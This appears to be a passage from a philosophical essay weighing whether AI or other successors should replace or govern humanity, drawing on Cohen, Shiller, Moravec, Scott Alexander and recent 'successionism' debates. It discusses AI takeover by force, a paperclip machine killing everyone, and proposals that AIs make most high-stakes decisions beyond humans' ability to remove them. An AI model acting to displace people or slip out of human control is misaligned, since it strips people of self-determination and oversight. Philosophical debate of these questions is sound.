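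On this view, we may favour humans only once we have met our duties to all persons. McMahan reached a similar conclusion in 2002. He doubted that sharing a species could be valuable in the relevant way, but thought that even if it were, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans and would not lower the standard for how we treat anyone else. A human doctor might see a human patient before an equally urgent alien one, but she could not let the alien die to spare a human a week of pain.

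Pugh and colleagues offer all this tentatively. They admit that Cottingham and Scheffler doubted whether partiality for humanity makes sense, and that if nobody can defend such partiality, it may be no better than racism.

The same three philosophers defend a bolder claim in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They think that if we could save either humanity or an advanced alien civilization that was objectively more valuable, we could permissibly save humanity, at least up to a point, just as someone may put her family ahead of the greater good. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that species is only a tie-breaker between persons, because in this case the two options are not equally valuable.

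Perhaps the two claims are compatible if the reason to save humanity is more than the sum of the reasons to save each human. The shared history continues when one person dies in a fire, but if everyone dies, it ends, along with everything that people were still doing together. Anyone who values that history for its own sake therefore has an additional reason to save humanity. They don't give this explanation, but their view seems to need something like it.

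They also point out that a weak reason may be enough when nobody yet exists who has a claim against us. An alien in a burning building has a claim to rescue, but we can't harm a superior "post-human" by deciding not to create it. So they accept that partiality could justify refusing to replace humans with better successors, even if replacement would clearly be better from an impartial point of view. Robert Adams briefly suggested much the same in 1979. If they are right, Ben may prefer a human future to the fourth future even if the minds in the fourth would have somewhat better lives, provided we choose before those minds exist.

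Partiality gives much less support to keeping humans exactly as they are. Ageing takes away abilities that humans value, so life-extending technologies would preserve much of what partiality is supposed to protect. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that even changes to our moral dispositions could help humans cooperate on their joint projects, and might be necessary if small groups became able to destroy everyone. On their account, partiality counts against a technology only if it would break the continuity of human history or people's connections with one another, and they admit that it is unclear how we could tell whether a technology would do this.

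### Keeping what we already have

These arguments all depend on a relation that would justify favouring humans. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen began instead with the fact that humans already exist. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, an essay published in 2011 after his death, he defended a bias toward keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable.

Cohen imagines a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, arguing that this would improve the undergraduates' education, which is the college's purpose. An older professor replies that teaching only undergraduates is part of the college's identity, which its members may reasonably want to preserve. He adds that the college is a valuable creation, so outsiders have a reason to preserve it too.

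These replies correspond to two ways of valuing a thing, which Pugh and colleagues illustrate with examples of their own:

- *Particular valuing.* Suppose we could build a finer pyramid at Giza, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid and using the same spot. We might refuse because we value the existing pyramid itself, and not just the amount of beauty or grandeur it contains.
- *Personal valuing.* A family keeps a battered dining table that they could easily replace, because a relative they loved built it or because they remember the conversations they had around it. The table may have no value apart from its relation to them.

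Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to keep human beings: they have a certain sort of value, and "they are us". He would hesitate even to eliminate envy through a genetic change, partly because our bad traits are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

Only the second kind of reason is partial. A visitor from another galaxy could value humanity as we value the Great Pyramid, but could hardly feel about it as the family feels about their table. Later philosophers writing about humanity's survival have also disagreed about which kind of reason matters more. Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, which gives people a reason to preserve it apart from the happiness of the extra people who would live. R. Jay Wallace thinks people are attached to humanity, so their concern for its future is more like love. If Frick is right, the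 visitor has a reason to want humanity to survive, but she presumably has the same reason to preserve other species of persons. Wallace can explain why humans should care about their own species in particular, but his explanation gives the visitor no reason to agree.

Scheffler's view is closer to Wallace's. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many people would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, and that even some everyday pleasures would seem less worthwhile. He expects much the same reaction to a second scenario, in which everyone is infertile but nobody dies early. He concludes that what we value depends, more than we realise, on other people living after us. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that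 our reasons to care about those people come largely from attachments we already have, including a love of humanity itself.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu similarly suggest that a person's life has less meaning if she can't see herself as part of a joint human enterprise, even one made up mostly of strangers. They note that this gives her a reason to be partial to humanity only as long as she expects to benefit. Hurka's appeal to the past doesn't have that limitation.

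Some of the projects in Scheffler's scenarios do not need human heirs, however. A cancer researcher whose species was dying out would take little comfort in intelligent machines inheriting her laboratory, because there would be no patients. A physicist might take considerable comfort if she expected the machines to understand her work and continue it. A novelist would probably wonder whether they would understand her jokes. So the scenarios support a general attachment to whoever comes after us, but they support an attachment to humans in particular only for some of the things we do.

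Cohen's college example is more useful for the question of authorship, because the older professor wants the college to keep doing a particular job. If making our own discoveries is part of what humanity is, as teaching undergraduates is part of what the college is, then his argument gives us a reason to prefer the first future to the second. But humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have done modern science for only a few hundred of them, so telling our own stories and deciding how to live together are more plausible parts of our identity. A conservative like Cohen might therefore let machines take over physics but refuse to let them govern us.

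Even then, the refusal would allow exceptions. Cohen accepted that we may replace a valuable thing if the new one is much better, though it would be fitting to mourn the old one. Someone who agreed with him could welcome the fourth future, if it were good enough, and still be sad that humans would not be there.

### Would we choose it if we didn't already have it?

People often prefer whatever they have merely because they have it, and Pugh and colleagues suspect Cohen's conservatism may be nothing more than this *status quo bias*. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they say this would be bad too but can't explain why the present amount is best, we have reason to suspect bias.

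Suppose someone opposes a drug that would make people less envious. We can ask whether they would like people to be more envious. If not, it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of envy. They may have a good reason to oppose both changes, for instance that changing it in either direction would be risky, but many people will find that they don't have one.

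Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who appeal to the costs of change. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than ever unless somebody reverses the treatment. Few people would want to reverse it. Anyone who would leave it in place but opposes raising intelligence today seems attached to whatever level we start from.

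These tests work against someone who says that a change would make things worse. But the family can want to keep their table without thinking it is the best possible one, or even one they would have chosen in a shop. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can be rational, because it may be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. On this view, the mere fact that we already have a thing can matter, and the reversal test can't show otherwise, because it assumes that only the quality of the outcomes counts.

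I would be too quick, though, to conclude that Nebel has rescued human authorship.

His reply supports keeping whatever valuable arrangement exists at the time, so once machines had done the important work for a thousand years, it would support leaving the work with them.

A different reversal can show whether someone wants human authorship or only wants things to stay as they are. In this case, a disease leaves humans unable to do research for several generations, machines do it well in the meantime, and then the disease disappears. Anyone who would want humans to take back some of the research isn't merely attached to the status quo, because the status quo is that machines do the research. Ben might want this if he thinks humans are at their best when they make things together. Someone who would leave all the research to the machines has less reason to object to handing it over now.

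### What loyalty to humans permits and requires

Lange distinguishes partiality that morality merely permits from partiality that it requires. A drummer may practise when she could be doing something better for the world, but she may also give up the drums. A father, however, does something wrong if he stops looking after his child. Shared history seems to permit at least a modest preference for humans, such as spending money on keeping humanity going or choosing a human future over an equally good one without humans.

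It is less clear that shared history requires any of this. Lange does mention members of one's own species among those to whom people might have special duties, but failing in such a duty normally wrongs a particular person, and humans who never come to exist can't complain that nobody created them. Living people might complain if others abandoned a project on which they had spent their lives, as a band might complain about a singer who left mid-tour. That could require people to consult one another before handing science over to machines, but it would not require them to keep it forever.

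Other minds have their own objection to this partiality, which Scheffler calls the *distributive objection*. Lange explains it with a society of three people, A, B and C, who all have general duties to one another. When A and B become friends, they gain both the friendship and a claim to special help from each other. C gains nothing, and A and B will now put each other before C whenever they can help only one person. If A and B are humans and C is the only alien on Earth, C may fairly ask why those who already have company should also get extra help.

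One answer is that A and B now owe each other more without owing C any less. This works if there is enough for everyone, but if A has only one dose of medicine, giving it to B leaves C without any. Abizadeh and Gilabert therefore argue that no relationship is unconditionally valuable. They think a relationship creates special responsibilities only if it respects the equal moral worth of everyone, including those outside it. They were writing about human beings, but if C is a person too, the same condition should apply. C would then have a strong claim to the medicine if C were much sicker than B.

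Partiality toward humans can also count against human authorship. The patients waiting for Clara's cure are human, so loyalty to humans is a reason to let a faster machine find it. Most of the people who made the long history of human medicine were trying to cure the sick, so keeping patients waiting would be a poor way to honor them. That weakens Clara's case if she appeals to that history and to how much it would mean for a human to finish the work.

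## The impartial view and the case for accepting successors

Clara's patients want a cure and may not care who finds it. On an impartial view, something similar is true of whole futures. If a future contains enough happiness, knowledge and beauty, it doesn't matter whether humans are the ones who have them. It might therefore be no loss, or even a gain, if other minds took our place. Some people find this conclusion obvious and others find it monstrous. The argument for it has five steps:

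1. How good a future is depends on the goods in it, such as happiness, knowledge and beauty.
2. A given amount of such a good counts the same whoever has it.
3. Minds that aren't human could have as much of these goods as humans do, or far more.
4. So a future in which such minds replaced humans could be as good as a human future, or far better.
5. If we can bring about a far better future at a modest cost, we have a strong reason to do so.

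The argument doesn't require a low opinion of humans. In the original comparison of the four futures, lives go equally well, and an impartial person may have no preference. The argument goes further, because that person has to prefer the fourth future once the lives in it are better or more numerous.

Someone who thinks human authorship has final value will reject the second step, because on their view a human discovery has something that an identical alien discovery lacks. Ben can accept the first four steps and say that his loyalty to his own people, if their shared history justifies it, counts against the reason given in the fifth. Ana might accept the whole argument if the list of goods includes struggle and understanding.

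*Superhuman Moral Standing* raises the possibility that some future being could matter more than a human, which most philosophers deny. This would further strengthen the case for successors, but it contradicts the second step, because the same pain would count for more in a successor than in one of us. An impartial person doesn't need this idea to favor successors, since they could simply have more of what is good.

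### The lives that would never happen

For a total utilitarian, the value of a future depends on how many lives it contains and how well they go. Successors might do better on both counts. Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady size, with lifetimes of a hundred years, about 500 trillion people would still be born. Later writers who imagine minds running on computers throughout the galaxy arrive at numbers with more than forty digits.

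Such numbers motivate the view that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of the future it would prevent. Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people, and a disaster that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two disasters was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one, because the last 1 per cent could have had descendants for a very long time. Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for everyone to refuse to have children.

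But an opportunity is lost only if nobody takes it. Total utilitarians therefore have to treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss if nobody comes after us, and as a far smaller one if happy successors do. Killing eight billion people would still be dreadful, but the years they lost would be very few compared with those lived by the trillions who followed.

### Shiller's proposal

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, concludes that we should "engineer our extinction". Shiller assumes that we'll be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out. The land, energy and materials that now keep humans alive could then support beings with much better lives.

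His moral premise is the *Future Beneficence Principle*, which says that we should make future generations much better off if we can do it at a "comparatively low cost", even if this changes who those generations are. He defends it with a principle that is harder to reject, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, people who damage the climate for profit can't excuse themselves by saying that future people will owe their existence to the damage.

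Shiller thinks anyone who accepts the second principle should accept the first. If our choices determine who will exist, we can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, not raise or lower the well-being of any particular future person. He sees no important difference between harming the future and failing to benefit it. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the long run, so if benefits couldn't make up for harms, we could hardly do anything.

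This is a good reply to someone who thinks we may ignore the future, but a weaker one to someone who thinks we owe future generations decent lives but not necessarily the best possible ones. On that view, it would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet, because their lives would be bad, but not wrong to leave them good lives when we could have created other beings with superb ones. Shiller calls human lives "quite suboptimal", which does not mean they are bad. As a parallel to his own view, he cites Savulescu's claim that prospective parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, but many people, including many prospective parents, seem to think a good life is enough.

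Under his proposal, each generation could be smaller than the last, without anyone being killed or forced to do anything, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and he allows that people may have a right to choose natural children.

If people keep that right, though, some will use it, and their children may want children too. Humanity would then shrink without dying out. Shiller can accept this, since he says we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities for the sake of diversity. So a voluntary version of his proposal might leave humans a small minority, and someone quite partial to humans might accept that.

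Shiller considers an objection from Bradford's work that lives may be better when they include difficult achievements, and that beings without human imperfections would find nothing difficult. He grants that obstacles can improve a life, but answers that we could give artificial beings whatever obstacles were best for them. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. This argument is much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, and it seems right.

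Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects designing new beings to be easier than repairing old ones, and points out that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

The weakest point in the argument may be the phrase "comparatively low cost". How much we would lose depends on what we want. People who want grandchildren would lose a lot, and there are many of them. Scheffler's imagined infertile world suggests that some of their projects would also lose their point without human heirs. But Shiller counts the benefits to every generation that would ever follow. Almost any cost to one generation is comparatively low next to a permanent utopia, so on this reading the principle could require nearly any sacrifice from us.

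He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio* and reject one of its assumptions because they find the conclusion unacceptable. They could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so. They could also say that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations. He finds the first reply reasonable but precarious, because better science might one day rule it out.

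### What follows for delaying AI

The point about opportunity cost makes trouble for a common argument in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The argument is that we should delay advanced AI for the sake of the long-term future:

1. Extinction would destroy nearly all future value, whereas a delay of a few decades would only postpone it slightly.
2. Delaying AI would reduce the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.
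3. So we should delay AI even if the reduction is small and living people have to wait longer for new medicines.

The first step is true of an asteroid that leaves nobody behind. But AIs that wiped out humanity might build a civilization of their own, and a total utilitarian would have to consider how good it was. So the argument needs another premise, such as that the AIs wouldn't be conscious, would be miserable, or would care less than humans do about making lives go well. An impartial person can believe any of these. But people who would still want the delay even if convinced that the AIs would flourish must be relying on something other than total utilitarianism, and a preference for their own species is an obvious candidate.

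That criticism is correct as far as it goes, but we have some reason to expect AI civilizations to be worse than ours, even though we know so little about them. We know that humans are conscious and that many of them care about other beings' suffering. A machine that pursued some arbitrary goal might produce happiness only by accident. Humans also run factory farms, though, so a human civilization wouldn't necessarily be better.

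Uncertainty also gives an impartial person a reason to wait. Suppose successors could flourish for a billion years, and that in a century we could learn how to tell whether they were conscious. Waiting that century would give up one ten-millionth of their future. It would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of a good outcome by more than one in ten million and no other disaster happened first. This calculation gives no extra weight to humans, and it supports waiting only until the successors are good enough, not keeping the future for ourselves.

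It also gives almost no weight to the people who would die during that century. Someone who cared only about people now alive might want AI sooner, because it could bring treatments that save them, unless they thought AI was very likely to kill those people first. So loyalty to living humans can conflict with loyalty to the human species.

### Worthy successors

Some people in the technology industry have reached the impartial conclusion with little philosophical argument. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and that Musk agreed he was pro-human.

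Daniel Faggella has built a small movement around the idea that humans should create a *worthy successor*, and he interviews scientists and philosophers about what would make one worthy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the subject. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, protested that there was an option "where AI is just a tool for us".

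Faggella's guests have different successors in mind. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone, and the full title of his interview, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, includes "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness alone doesn't seem to be enough reason to step aside, because a conscious being could still be cruel or wretched. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilization that uses AI. That civilization might include many humans, who might even run it.

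Faggella's own term for what a successor should have more of is "potentia". Any single measure of worth is risky if we plan to maximize it. On one standard mathematical definition of complexity, for example, random noise is at least as complex as anything else, including brains and societies. The impartial argument is more convincing with a list of familiar goods such as happiness and knowledge, because we can at least ask whether a given successor would have them.

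In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks journalists pay too much attention to people who want separate AIs to displace us "like an invasive species". Others in Silicon Valley hope to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Whether those beings would still be *us* is a further question, but Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in either case. Some people think humans could live on beside superior beings. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it totally implausible, because we would be useless to such beings and would use up resources they wanted.

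This may correctly predict how some successors would behave, but it reflects badly on them. Many humans look after elderly relatives, and even giant pandas, without expecting anything useful in return. Beings that got rid of everyone they had no use for would be worse than those humans in an important respect, and it is hard to see what would make them worthy successors.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the movement's appeal psychologically. People who follow AI find its progress and its dangers painful to think about, so they are relieved to believe that our replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be true of some of them. Shiller also explains the other side psychologically, arguing that creatures attached to their own existence will resist any argument for ending it. We can't determine which side is right from either explanation.

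### Impartial people who would say no

Counting equal goods equally doesn't commit anyone to creating as many goods as possible, and people who accept the impartial view can disagree completely about extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that *going* extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about whether there is anything bad about *being* extinct, and their views fall into three families:

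- *Equivalence views.* Extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
- *Further-loss views.* Being extinct is bad as well, because of the happiness, art or science that will never exist, or because humanity's projects will remain unfinished.
- *Pro-extinctionist views.* Being extinct would be better than carrying on, although most people who think so are firmly opposed to killing anyone.

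Jan Narveson, who held an equivalence view, thought we have no obligation to keep humanity going. His utilitarianism is about the people who exist or will exist, so a happy life that never begins is no loss to anyone. By the same reasoning, we have no obligation to create happy machines. Someone who agrees with Narveson can count a machine's pain exactly as much as a human's and still reject Shiller's proposal. On this view, if AIs killed everyone, no number of happy AIs afterwards would make up for it.

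Total utilitarians hold a further-loss view, and Shiller's argument should worry them most. Others who hold such a view have to say what the further loss would be. Successors could make up for lost scientific knowledge more easily than for the end of human songs and jokes.

David Benatar is a pro-extinctionist, but his view doesn't support Shiller's. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Creating beings who could suffer would therefore be a misfortune, however happy they were on the whole. Creating beings who never suffered would escape that objection, but on Benatar's view it would be no better than leaving the planet empty.

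So the impartial argument depends on more than impartiality. Its fifth step assumes that we have reason to create good lives, not just to improve the lives of those who will exist anyway. Many people doubt this for reasons that have nothing to do with species.

### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander is willing in principle to let AIs inherit the future, but he wants to know what they would be like. In one of two stories he tells, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, quarrel about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. They still make art, though it is as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman. In the other, an unconscious machine that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and his list of conditions is a way to judge how close it comes to the first story.

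He puts consciousness first, and says that if it disappeared forever, all value might be lost. This wouldn't be a problem if any system clever enough to replace us had to be conscious, but consciousness might depend on something peculiar to a few kinds of mind. He notes that it seems closely linked to brain waves in humans, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since brain waves might only be how consciousness shows itself in brains, but nobody has a reliable test to use instead.

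Next, he would like the successors to be separate individuals. Millions of copies of a model may already be running at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This condition is harder to justify impartially. A total utilitarian would have no reason to prefer a billion small minds to one enormous mind that was as happy in total. Someone who values friendship, love or argument would, because these require at least two individuals.

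Alexander also hopes the successors would care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal brings some curiosity with it, since even the paperclip machine would study physics to make better machines. But he suspects that humans have music because of accidents in the design of their brains, so a mind built ruthlessly for one purpose might have none. An impartial person who thinks beauty is good in itself has a reason to regret the loss of music, while one who cares only about happiness would ask whether the successors enjoyed themselves in some other way.

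Some people hope to merge with AI so that nobody has to be replaced. Alexander doubts this will happen by default. He argues that people could have had swords or guns implanted in their arms, but it was always a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any period in which cyborgs would have the advantage to end before anyone knows how to make them.

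Apart from the one about merging, these conditions don't mention species, and a visitor from another galaxy could share them. But a successor could meet them. People whose only objection to the fourth future is that its minds might not be conscious should withdraw it if they learn that those minds are conscious.

### The claims of living people

Alexander would still feel some resistance even if the AIs met all his conditions. To explain it, he imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than we are. He asks whether we should destroy the fleet with microbes or a computer virus if we could, and bets that even Larry Page would say yes. He doesn't think this is speciesism, any more than it was racism for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. The aliens are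 violating rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept an AI successor that didn't take over by force.

Like the case against removing humans in Williams's story, this is an impartial reason, since the same rights would protect peaceful aliens from us.

Successors could also wrong living people without killing them, by frustrating their wishes. A total utilitarian who counts wishes will reply that the successors would have far more wishes of their own. But nobody has those wishes yet, and living people's wishes seem to have a claim on us that the wishes of merely possible minds lack. If we leave a person hungry, we can't make up for it by creating ten other people with appetites and feeding them. This claim doesn't entitle living people to decide everything about the distant future. A man's wish that nobody should ever live on Mars is hardly a reason to keep it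 empty for a million years.

Living people could also lose control of their society while remaining safe and comfortable. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be wiser, kinder and faster than humans. They would first have to show that they had no hidden motives, could reason well about ethics and had handled smaller decisions well. As a compromise, humans might keep control of nearby resources while AIs directed the use of distant ones. The blogger compares the arrangement to electing representatives, but voters can remove their representatives, and if humans could remove the AIs at will, they would have handed over little control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, complains that even optimistic visions of this sort leave little room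 for human self-determination. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, accuses effective altruists of being too open to such a handover. In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a clash among AI leaders over views held by some people at Anthropic. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his warning that people must not give up "legitimacy or self-determination"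 for the sake of efficiency or security. If Amodei is right, people could have a complaint against AI rulers even if those rulers made no mistakes, whereas Bentham's Bulldog points out that on several plausible views what matters is how good the decisions are, not whether people had a say in them.

### How much would humans have to count?

People who are partial to humans can accept that successors matter but give human well-being extra weight. Suppose the human future contains 100 units of well-being and the successor future contains 10,000. To prefer the human future, they would have to give human well-being more than 100 times the weight of successors' well-being. A gap that large is not unusual in this debate, since Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future left to humans would have less than a hundredth of the value of the best one.

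| Weight on human value | Human future | Successor future | Better by this reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impartial) | 100 | 10,000 | Successor |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 | Successor |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Successor |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |

The break-even weight here is 100, the successors' value divided by the humans' value. Ben would prefer the human future only if he counted a human's happiness more than a hundred times as much as a successor's. If it is hard to defend saving one unknown human instead of two aliens from a fire, a shared species seems to justify a weight of less than 2. Whatever weight Ben chooses, a large enough successor future will outweigh the human one. If the successors had a million units, the break-even weight would be 10,000.

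His loyalty matters more if he also has doubts about the successors. Suppose he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that they would be conscious, and that their future would be worthless if they weren't. Its expected value is then 5 per cent of 10,000, or 500 units. If he is impartial, that is still more than the human future's 100. If he gives the human future a weight of 10, it is worth 1,000 to him and he prefers it, though the weight wouldn't have been enough without the doubt.

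The possibility of misery matters even more. If the successors could have either 10,000 units of happiness or 10,000 units of misery, an impartial person should prefer the human future unless the chance of happiness is above 50.5 per cent.

Ben could avoid this arithmetic with a *lexical* rule, which puts human value first and considers other beings only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of words only when the first letters are the same. He would then choose the human future however many units the successors had. But he would also have to choose a future with 100 human units and billions of tortured machines over one with 99 human units and billions of happy ones. Few people would favor even their own children that strongly. If the successors adopted the same rule for themselves, they would sacrifice all of us for a slight improvement in their own lives.

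A rule against killing people or taking what belongs to them works differently, because it restricts what anyone may do to bring a future about. If the successors could get their 10,000 units only by killing living humans, the rule would forbid it. If humans freely had fewer and fewer children, the rule would not apply, and Ben would have to rely on his weights again. The rule would also forbid humans to destroy successors who already existed and were persons.

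Many people think such rules give way when enough is at stake, so that it might be right to kill one person to save a million. But saving a million people is different from creating a million happy ones. Almost nobody thinks we may kill a hermit to give his cottage to a couple who would raise two happy children there. So someone can allow exceptions to such rules and still deny that 10,000 units of new happiness would justify one.

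The table also assumes that one side gets everything. Suppose instead that the successors spread across many stars, and that only 300 of their 10,000 units would come from using the Earth. If they left the Earth to humans, who would get 100 units from it, the total would be 9,700 + 100 = 9,800. An impartial person would still prefer that the successors took it all, but only by 200 units. Ben would break even at a weight of 3 instead of 100. A fairly modest loyalty might therefore justify keeping a home for humans, but it could not justify keeping the rest of the universe from everyone else.

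All these sums also depend on which beings get the extra weight. If Ben counted the successors as his own people too, he would have to multiply both sides by the same number, and his loyalty would not change the result.

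## Which beings would count as one of us

Ben's loyalty can't guide him until he knows who his people are. He has no doubts about the humans alive today, but the third future contains descendants so changed that he couldn't have children with any of them. He might also wonder about a machine that grew up speaking his language. There are at least five tests he could use:

- *Species.* Members of *Homo sapiens* count as us.
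- *Ancestry.* Humans and their biological descendants count.
- *Culture.* Those who inherit human languages, stories and sciences and carry them on count.
- *Values.* Those who care about roughly what humans care about count.
- *Mutual recognition.* Those whom we regard as ours, and who regard us as theirs, count.

For people alive now, the five tests mostly agree. They give different answers about more unusual beings:

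| | Species | Ancestry | Culture | Values | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants who enhance themselves a little in each generation | Not in the end | Yes | Yes, if they keep it up | Perhaps not forever | With their parents, less surely with us |
| A copy of a human mind in a computer | No | Only through the original person | Yes | Yes, at first | Its family might disagree |
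| A robot raised in a human family | No | No | Yes | Probably | With that family at least |
| An AI trained on human writing | No | No | In part | Uncertain | With some people |
| Aliens who happen to share our values | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly, once we met them |

The species test, which counts only humans as one of us, is the strictest. In an essay on Berfrois, Erik Hoel considers four possible futures, including one of gene-edited supermen, and only the one in which humans stay much as they are strikes him as "not obviously horrible". Such a view is consistent, but if parents in every generation removed one more inherited disease, their distant descendants might belong to another species, and the test would then make them as foreign to us as aliens.

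If ancestry decides who counts as one of us, those descendants would count however they turned out, even if some of them lost the ability to think and lived like cattle. The robot in the human family could never count. Families themselves are more flexible, since they treat an adopted daughter as their own.

Aliens who share our values would count as one of us if shared values were the criterion, but loyalty doesn't usually depend on agreement. Ben's brother can reject everything Ben believes and still be his brother. Someone who favours whoever has the right values is favouring the values themselves, and could be content with a future without humans.

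Mutual recognition suits friends and fellow citizens, and it explains how an outsider could join the relay team. But newborn babies can't recognise anyone as theirs, and enslaved people were still human when slave owners refused to recognise them as such. A company could also build a robot that called its owners family, and many owners would probably call it family too. Recognition seems to need some other fact about the two parties to justify it.

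### Mind children

For machines, the most promising test is culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec relied on it in *Mind Children* (1988), where he argued roughly as follows:

1. Humans inherit genes, but they also inherit a culture that exists outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers.
2. Machines do more and more of the work of maintaining this culture.
3. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they will pass the culture from one generation of machines to the next without us.
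4. Those who inherit a culture descend from those who passed it on.
5. So the machines will be our children, and we should want them to surpass us.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls such machines "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", perhaps after a comfortable retirement.

The fourth step is more than a play on words. Moravec points out that our genes usually survive us while much of what we learned dies with us, and a violin teacher may leave more of herself in her pupils than in her own children. But inheriting a culture can't be enough to make someone a descendant. Conquerors who seize a city inherit its libraries, and we don't consider them its people's children. For cultural descent to resemble parenthood, someone presumably has to pass the culture on willingly, and the heir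 has to take it up. An AI trained on human writing meets these conditions only in part, because its makers meant it to learn from the writing, but most of the writers didn't know their work would be used that way.

Even if the machines are our children, the fifth step needs more support. Parents make way for their children because they will die anyway, but a species doesn't have to die of old age. A healthy woman of forty can want her daughter to surpass her without having a duty to disappear.

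Moravec didn't always think of the machines as a parent would. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he expects "few qualms" about keeping very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage" so that their industries can pay for everyone's retirement.

In the same essay he writes that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" (a phrase Faggella's movement now uses) or will have transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". The difference matters enormously to Ben, because his people have been replaced if the first description is right and still exist if the second is.

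Moravec draws a legal boundary too. He would let people improve themselves within broad human limits, but anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to renounce legal standing as a human. These "ex-humans" would lose the vote, their subsidised income and the right to live on Earth, and would get enough money to settle in space. Voters might let one copy of a person stay while another left. Both copies could have the same memories, so the boundary can't depend on who remembers a human life. Moravec's reason for it is safety, and just as a family can keep a dangerous relative at a distance without denying that he is a relative, people could keep an ex-human off Earth and still count them as one of us.

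### The apes and the llamas

In 1995 remarks collected by Elon University, Moravec says that we can change ourselves and can also build "robot children". Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond human limits, often compare changing ourselves to evolution. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes them as believing that humans will become posthumans on "the same gradient scale" on which apes became human. If we are glad that apes turned into us, it seems inconsistent to object to whatever comes next.

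*Why I am not a successionist* replies that something else could follow us in two very different ways. The essay accepts very gradual improvement if each generation comes from the one before, the generations endorse the change, and nobody is "replaced" at any particular instant. It compares this to our evolution from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). It contrasts this with an imagined case in which the chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilized the chimps and took over the planet.

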